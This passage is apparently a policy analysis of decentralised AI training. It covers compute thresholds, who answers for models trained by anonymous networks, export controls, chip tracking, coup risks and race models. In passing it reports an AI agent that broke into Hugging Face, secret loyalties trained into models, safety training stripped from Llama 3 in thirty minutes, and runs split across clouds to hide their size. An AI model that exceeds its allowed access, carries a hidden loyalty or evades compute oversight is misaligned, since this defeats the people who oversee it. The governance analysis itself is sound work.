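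SB 53, which set up the CalCompute consortium, took effect in January 2026. A 2023 federal order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes the June order that introduced the benchmarks.

No decentralised run has come close to the higher thresholds.

| Model | Who supplied the compute | FLOP | Relative to 10²⁵ | Relative to 10²⁶ |
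|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and a network of contributors | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Covenant-72B | Open network | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% | 0.5% |
| Marin 535B | A charity | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | One company | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 6% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss supercomputing centre | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One company | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times | 38% |
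| Grok 4 | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |

The time it would take a network to reach 10²⁵ FLOP depends on how fast the largest decentralised runs grow:

years = ln(10²⁵ / 4.8 × 10²³) / ln(yearly growth)

At 20-fold growth a year, the rate Epoch AI measured from 2020 to 2025, a network would reach that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B. At 2.7-fold a year, the average since INTELLECT-1, it would take three years. Reaching California's threshold would take 1.8 years at the faster rate and 5.4 years at the slower one.

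Better methods already weaken the thresholds more than decentralised training does. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and GPT-5 is well above it, although the two perform about equally well. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper, but raising it exempts models as capable as the ones it originally covered. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

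The way these rules count compute gives decentralised networks no advantage. Training over slow links wastes compute, and the wasted operations still count towards the total. If a network needs three times as much compute as a data centre, then a network that uses 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that a data centre could train with 3.3 × 10²⁴.

### Assumptions that decentralised training weakens

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed from decentralised training by how many parties supply the compute and how many sites it occupies. xAI was the only supplier for Grok 3 and trained it at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, which makes that run distributed. INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralised training, used compute from many suppliers at many sites. They knew of no run with many suppliers at one site, though training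 at a jointly funded European laboratory would qualify.

Distributed training changes little for regulators, because the companies that use it remain easy to identify. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre compute to train frontier models, even when it is spread over many locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and laying fibre between large sites requires visible construction. Although the article's title says "decentralized", this argument is about distributed training by known companies. It applies to networks of strangers only while they are too small to train frontier models.

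Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training without any central coordinator, which is stricter than most companies' definition. They distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where a single server combines everyone's updates, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns work and monitors the machines. A network would have to remove both to meet their definition, and in 2025 they found that no training protocol had done so. INTELLECT-2 had both kinds. Covenant-72B had largely removed algorithmic centralisation, because its participants combined the updates themselves, but Covenant AI still set the rules of the run.

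Even a partly decentralised run has no large building for an inspector to visit. A participant with one server looks like any other small customer of a data centre. But an open network has to recruit strangers, so it can hardly keep its existence secret. Pluralis displayed its machines on a public dashboard. Regulators would probably find out about such a run sooner than about a secret one at a frontier developer. They would find it much harder to identify the participants. Covenant-72B's 70 participants, for example, were known only by their network identities.

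A private group does not need to publicise its training run, and could try to hide the run's size by splitting it among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They think low-communication methods make it more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers the same problem. Thresholds on cluster size may therefore not be enough by themselves.

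Reporting duties also depend on someone planning the whole run. The EU requires a provider to estimate its compute before pretraining and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act's rationale is that developers allocate their compute in advance and so know what to expect. The organiser of an open run doesn't know how many machines will join or how long they will stay. Covenant AI could only estimate how much text its participants had processed, even after its run had ended. An organiser could still limit the run's total compute or notify the Commission as a precaution.

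Some proposals go further and rely on being able to stop a dangerous model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that American lawmakers want developers to include a way to suspend or shut down their models. The proposal followed an incident in July in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a duty can work only if the developer controls the machines.

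The decentralised runs so far had people who could stop them. Prime Intellect could have turned off its central cluster, and Pluralis could have withdrawn its machines from the first and last stages. Participants in Covenant AI's run exchanged updates through one company's storage, so losing that service would at least have interrupted the run.

A finished open-weight model is harder to withdraw because anyone may have a copy. Kryś and colleagues point out that running one for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres, where authorities can intervene. A network that also ran models on its members' machines could remove that last point of control.

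A network with locked weights would pose a different problem. Its model stops working if any one stage loses all its machines, and outsiders have no copies to keep running. But if nobody controls the network, a regulator would have to find the owners of those machines and persuade or compel them to leave. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, which supports decentralised training, discusses this difficulty and argues that such networks would still reduce the risks from frontier models.

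### Who answers for a model trained by 70 strangers

Covenant-72B is a good test of the EU's rules on responsibility because its 70 or more anonymous participants may live in many countries. The model generates text and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, so the Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose model. The duties for such a model fall on its provider, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. These duties also apply to providers outside the EU, and to models given away as part of a commercial activity.

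Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when different people or organisations develop a model for a collaborative or consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaborative itself. The Commission decides case by case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that contracts between the members matter.

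Covenant AI fits the description of a coordinator well. It designed the run, limited how many updates counted, changed the learning rate and released the model. Its participants supplied computation in return for coins, much as contractors would. Taking part alone is unlikely to make them providers, and a website that hosts the finished weights isn't one either. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reach a different conclusion.

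Covenant AI also released the model under the Apache licence, which should qualify it for the Act's open-source exemptions. Under these, the provider does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still has to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. That summary may be hard to get exactly right when participants can change the training software and add their own text.

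The exemptions don't apply if users have to pay for access. Covenant-72B probably qualifies, because its users pay nothing and its contributors received coins for supplying compute. But the Commission interprets payment broadly, and a regulator might argue that the organisers profit indirectly if the model's success raises the price of their coins. Pluralis's proposed networks with locked weights would not qualify, because users would pay for access and could not download the model. This arrangement could fund larger training runs, but it would also bring more duties.

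The open-source exemptions don't apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. The coordinator would have to assess the model's risks and protect it from theft. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with pretraining, so both duties would apply during training. The coordinator would have difficulty protecting the model from theft if every anonymous participant received the full weights, as in the Covenant-72B run. Splitting the model into stages would help, though the coordinator would still need a complete copy for testing.

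Most networks that train an existing model further would escape these duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the total compute used to train Covenant-72B.

California's SB 53 also seems to make the organiser responsible, because it defines a developer as someone who trained a frontier model or initiated its training. But an organiser with less than $500 million in revenue would avoid the heaviest duties even if training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

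These rules stop working if a network really has no coordinator. The EU could treat the collaborative as the provider, but the collaborative might have no address to write to and no bank account to pay a fine from. European companies that sold products built on the model would be easier to reach. But under the guidelines, such a company becomes the model's provider only if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and a leaderless network would have nobody to make that decision.

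### Export controls and pooled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the new definition of restricted chips covers the right ones, because buyers who had legally avoided the earlier rules turned to smuggling. Ansari points out that the controls do not provide a way to check who uses a chip after it is sold. They also do not stop a restricted company from renting similar chips through a cloud service, so American officials have proposed rules for remote access.

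An open network makes remote access even harder to regulate, because nobody has to rent a whole cluster. Owners in different countries keep their chips where they are and exchange only updates to the model. If the network doesn't check identities, its organisers can't tell whether a participant is subject to sanctions.

So far a Chinese participant would have gained little from this, because anyone can download Covenant-72B and Chinese developers already train models with far more compute. The concern would become serious if a network trained a model that Chinese developers could not train themselves and shared it only with its members.

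Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, because low-communication methods let developers use scattered chips but do not reduce the number they need. Pooling can even increase that number, since slow links waste some of the work. They suggest that the rules give more weight to memory speed and to the connections between chips inside a server, which still matter when the links between sites are slow.

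Critics also doubt the chip controls because earlier export controls helped foreign competitors. CEPA's *H200* notes that American software companies lost ground to foreign rivals while the United States restricted encryption exports, and recovered after it lifted the restrictions in 1999. Controls on satellite parts led Europe to subsidise its own suppliers. Hyperdimensional adds that the chip controls give Chinese researchers another reason to work on training across scattered machines. This is a real drawback of the policy, but even with its own chips, China still has far less computing capacity than the United States.

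### Whether chips remain a usable lever

Some sceptics reject the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that AI is one result of the worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, not a distinct technology that a government can single out. In his view, rules aimed at AI in general will either fail or require an extraordinary centralisation of power. Mueller's related paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing", by which he means the whole system and not just distributed training. He would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

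The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller works with, applies this argument to proposals for a worldwide pause. It argues that every major government would have to join and open its computing facilities to inspection, although each would gain by cheating. Compliant countries could not force a powerful one to stop, and an effective pause would need systematic surveillance of computing everywhere.

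Decentralised training strengthens this objection to a pause, because a pause has to catch every capable training run. It weakens a rule like SB 53 much less, because that rule needs to reach only a handful of companies and doesn't try to control ordinary computers. Even Hyperdimensional, which is sceptical of compute thresholds, considers them adequate for getting the largest developers to talk to the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly accepts that controls on compute can serve some domestic aims but finds them unsuitable as the basis for governing frontier AI in general.

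Supporters of hardware controls reply that regulators can concentrate on data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that it will probably never be feasible to use large numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful relative to the best of the day. The small size of present networks supports this. The paper concludes that rules need only cover the most advanced capabilities at any given time and can let older ones spread. Such rules are enough if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if a particular ability is dangerous in anyone's hands. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favours strong controls, lists as open questions the state of distributed training and the number of chips that governments could not quickly locate.

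Reinforcement learning works better over slow links than pretraining does, and Transformer notes that more of the work could therefore move to small facilities. This may eventually weaken the case for watching only the largest sites.

### Proposed responses

The simplest response is to give duties to the people who organise a training run. The EU's guidelines largely do this already but could state more clearly which roles make someone a coordinator. These could include the group that publishes the training software, the validators who decide which updates count and whoever releases the model. Naming every contributor as a provider would achieve little, since someone who lent a graphics card for a week cannot test the finished model. It would also discourage honest volunteers more than anonymous ones.

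Cloud companies could be required to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks identify people who open accounts. Ansari rates such checks as feasible in the near term and notes that providers already keep billing records of chip types and hours. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and receive a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would also have to share information, because a single company sees only its own part of a run. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they are doing.

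A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. It would cover the B200 servers that Covenant AI expected its participants to have, since these are expensive and come from a single designer. Extending it to the gaming cards in Pluralis's network would mean tracking the property of millions of ordinary people, with little benefit while such networks remain small.

Controls inside the chip could be more precise. One design adds a second processor, sealed against tampering, which monitors the main chip and could probably detect or block unauthorised training across several sites. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the controls would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started in 2026, they would be common between about 2031 and 2034, though older chips would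 still lack them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that such controls would be a government-imposed security weakness and might drive some users to an underground market.

All of these measures depend on accurate records. Ansari finds that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical means of checking the figures. Insiders can expose a false report, and SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but contributors to an open network usually aren't employees. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, also protects self-employed people and volunteers, but only if they learned of the breach through their work. Extending protection to anyone who helps run a training network would require few resources and would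 also cover validators, who may be the first to notice that a run is much larger than its organisers have reported.

Payments are another source of records. Open networks often pay in cryptocurrency, and contributors who want ordinary money usually have to sell their coins through an exchange, which may know who they are. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators did not have this use in mind when they wrote the rules for cryptocurrency. The exchanges could help identify a network's largest earners, but not participants who are unpaid or keep their coins.

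## Whether spreading compute makes AI safer or more dangerous

If nobody can identify a network's participants, no government can easily order them to stop. Some people who work on AI see that as the main danger of decentralised training, and others see it as the main attraction. Someone can help train a model without being able to use it, or use a model without any chance of training the next one, but both sides tend to speak of "access" to AI as if it were one thing.

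### Training, using and controlling a model

The table separates the powers people can have over a model. Changing a model means training it further to alter its behaviour, and stopping it means making it unavailable to everyone.

| Model | Who can train it | Who can use it | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model (Anthropic's Fable 5) | Its developer | Customers whom the developer and its government allow | Its developer | Its developer, or a government that gives the developer orders |
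| A company's open-weight model (Kimi K2.5) | Its developer | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Open network that releases its weights (Covenant-72B) | Contributors, under the organiser's rules | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Network that keeps its weights in fragments (Pluralis's proposal) | Contributors, under the organiser's rules | Paying users | Whoever controls the network's software | Whoever controls the software, or all the owners of one stage acting together |

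Open weights let more people use a model, but they don't give more people the means to train one. Anyone with suitable servers can run Kimi K2.5, but few could afford to train a model like it, and Moonshot alone decides whether to release a successor. People who download the model still gain some control, because they can train their copies further and nobody can take those copies away.

When a network keeps its weights in fragments, its contributors carry out the training but none of them can run the model alone. BlockTrain, which trains each block of layers separately, has the same effect. In an experiment by Toth and Oprisa, a coordinator still averaged the workers' updates and assembled the model. They also ran a test model of up to 75.8 billion parameters on three machines connected over the public internet, and every answer needed all three. The organiser of such a network may keep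 most of the control even though contributors share the work of training, as the dispute over Bittensor showed.

Spreading compute can reduce one danger while increasing another, because each of the main safety arguments concerns a different column of the table. Developers race each other to train models, criminals need to use and change them, and a would-be dictator wants control that opponents lack.

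### The danger of a few owners

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace these people, which would let a very small group take over even an established democracy.

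Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. A few people at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while its opponents had only weaker ones. They recommend rules against such uses, checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities.

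Spreading compute helps most with the last of these dangers, exclusive access. Releasing only a model's weights helps less, because everyone gets the same model but not the compute to run as many copies. An opponent who used all of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, to run OpenAI's model could run one copy for every 320 that OpenAI could have run at the end of 2025.

How openly people work matters more for secret loyalties than how widely compute is spread. Outsiders can inspect Marin's training text and code as well as its weights, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. But in an open network, an anonymous contributor might slip one past tests like Gauntlet's. Having more developers would do little to prevent an army of obedient machines, since a government could buy models from ten companies and set them all to obey the same person.

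Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 409* (2025) that pooled training could let "loose federations" of organisations join the few companies able to train powerful models. In the same issue, he summarised the researcher Michael Nielsen's argument that AI would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, because it would give them so much power. Nielsen also worries that AI would make catastrophic technologies easier to build. His argument is therefore a reason to fear powerful AI both when it has a single owner and when it has very many.

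### The US government and Anthropic in 2026

Two disputes between the United States and Anthropic are the best recent evidence of how easily a government can command a frontier developer. In the first, over a $200 million Pentagon contract, the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's Claude models to any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

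Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training restrictions into Claude, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

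Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly and honestly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) points out that the government may now be able to use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

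The second dispute began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or the related, less restricted Mythos 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. Anthropic received the order and announced the shutdown on the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

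The government apparently feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Let's Get Spatial's *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he presented the order as a last resort.

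The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

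Supporters of decentralised AI treated the shutdown as proof of their case. In The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, the investor Jake Brukhman says large companies and the government can cut off people's access to AI at will. Bittensor's coin rose by as much as 30% within 12 hours. But another investor, Jesus Rodriguez, says in the same article that the gap between decentralised and centralised models has widened. A third, Haseeb Qureshi, expects cryptocurrency networks to be more useful for running existing open-weight models privately than for training new ones.

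Many people who want stronger oversight also disliked the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that governments probably need power over truly dangerous models, but calls this decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Just Security notes that the June executive order explicitly did not create a licensing system, and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

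Critics on the right and left nevertheless described the result as licensing in practice, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, including restrictions on speech. Developers can also influence government. Months before the shutdown, Sacks had said that Anthropic's safety warnings could lead to rules that favoured established companies.

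The Commerce Department could have sent the June order to Pluralis or Prime Intellect too, because their networks could not train without the companies' own machines. Copies of an open-weight model would have kept working despite such an order. But the Pentagon dispute shows that releasing the weights also takes away a developer's power to refuse a government. Anthropic could refuse the military's demands only because it controlled Claude. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have trained the restrictions away without asking anyone.

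### Why more competitors may take more risks

People who favour concentration worry that competing developers will neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more for winning than skimping on safety does.

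Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth se more than letting another team win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. At the equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

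se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With n teams, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is as follows.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
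|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so the last row is probably the closest to reality. In that case, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

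s = Δ/e

In the model, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. A network with 1/2,000 of the leader's compute would not be in second place, so it wouldn't affect that choice. The model gives much more reason to worry about a second company catching up with the leader than about small open projects.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out a lot. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions can only reduce a team's chance of winning. In reality, precautions may also help a team compete, since customers may prefer an AI that reliably does what they ask. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that markets, liability law and regulation can all give companies reasons to invest in safety. The model also counts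 a safe AI with a single owner as a success even if the owner uses it to seize power, so it can't be used to compare the danger of racing with the danger of a coup.

In another model, from *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the need for regulation depends on how long the race lasts. If a team can win quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, which suggests a need for regulation. In a longer race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, and strict rules could then do harm.

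### Misuse of models that anyone can change

Users of a closed model can try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, but people who have the weights can remove the safeguards through further training. Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one GPU, which would cost about a dollar at current rental prices. The original developer can't see anyone doing this or cut off their access.

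The clearest record of harm concerns AI-generated images of child abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark web forum. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The foundation warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

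There is less evidence about hacking and biological weapons. Qureshi compares ungated frontier AI to a bazooka and does not want North Korea to have a model like Mythos. The Defiant reports a record number of cryptocurrency hacks in April 2026, about 30, and says analysts link much of the money stolen this year to North Korea. But it doesn't trace any of the attacks to an open-weight model.

Some safeguards can survive limited retraining. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data so that their models never learned it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text, far more than models given safeguards after pretraining. By the rule of thumb, that training takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on one H100 for less than $20. An attacker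 with more text could train for longer. The models could also use dangerous information included in the prompt.

The same approach would work badly against hacking, because a model that had never learned to find flaws in code would be a poor programmer. Anthropic says the method that alarmed the government in June mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day.

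Closed models are not secure either. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly, but the company expects someone eventually will. Keeping the model closed lets Anthropic watch for attacks and stop them. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, which reduces their privacy.

Kryś and colleagues want governments to judge decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do by other means. By that test, current networks add very little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can download a much stronger one than Covenant-72B. The networks would add more risk if companies such as Moonshot stopped releasing weights. They are also well suited to further training of existing models, so they could keep improving the last weights those companies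 had released.

Restricting the best closed model mainly delays the spread of its capabilities. Schneier on Security assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind Fable, and open models less than a year. A company in Prague used a much smaller model with a better harness to reproduce the few security results from Anthropic that outsiders could verify. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. Improving one doesn't require a large data centre, so rules about training compute don't cover this way of making a model more capable.

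### Positions in between

A delay is useful if defenders use the time. According to Transformer, one official said Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a longer view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

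Kryś and colleagues also call for more research on resilience, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and good defences are possible. Resilience seems more promising against hacking than against biological threats, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

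Staged release can give defenders a model before the public gets it. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over about nine months. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few organisations in April 2026, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their own software before the public got Fable in June. But somebody has to choose who gets access first. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". If officials can reserve the strongest models for their allies, staged release creates the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Publishing the selection criteria and setting a fixed end date for restricted access would reduce that risk.

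Others want several independent developers under public supervision. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed after the June shutdown about whether Europe should have its own. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said that Europe needed more than one, because companies might stop releasing open weights. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and preferred contracts for access to American models, backed by credible trade threats. A contract would have helped little in June, when a government order stopped Anthropic from serving its customers, so Röttger's plan depends heavily on those threats. Schneier on Security argues for publicly funded open models and harnesses, so that outsiders can see how their makers balance safety against capability.

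The race model suggests how supervision could reduce the risk of having several developers. The risk of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, s, so if every team had to keep s at 0.95 or above, the risk could not exceed 5%, however many teams competed. Regulators would have to enforce this minimum on every team with a chance of winning, which they can do while those teams are a dozen or so known companies. An anonymous network could ignore the rule, but in this model that would matter only if the network had a chance of winning.
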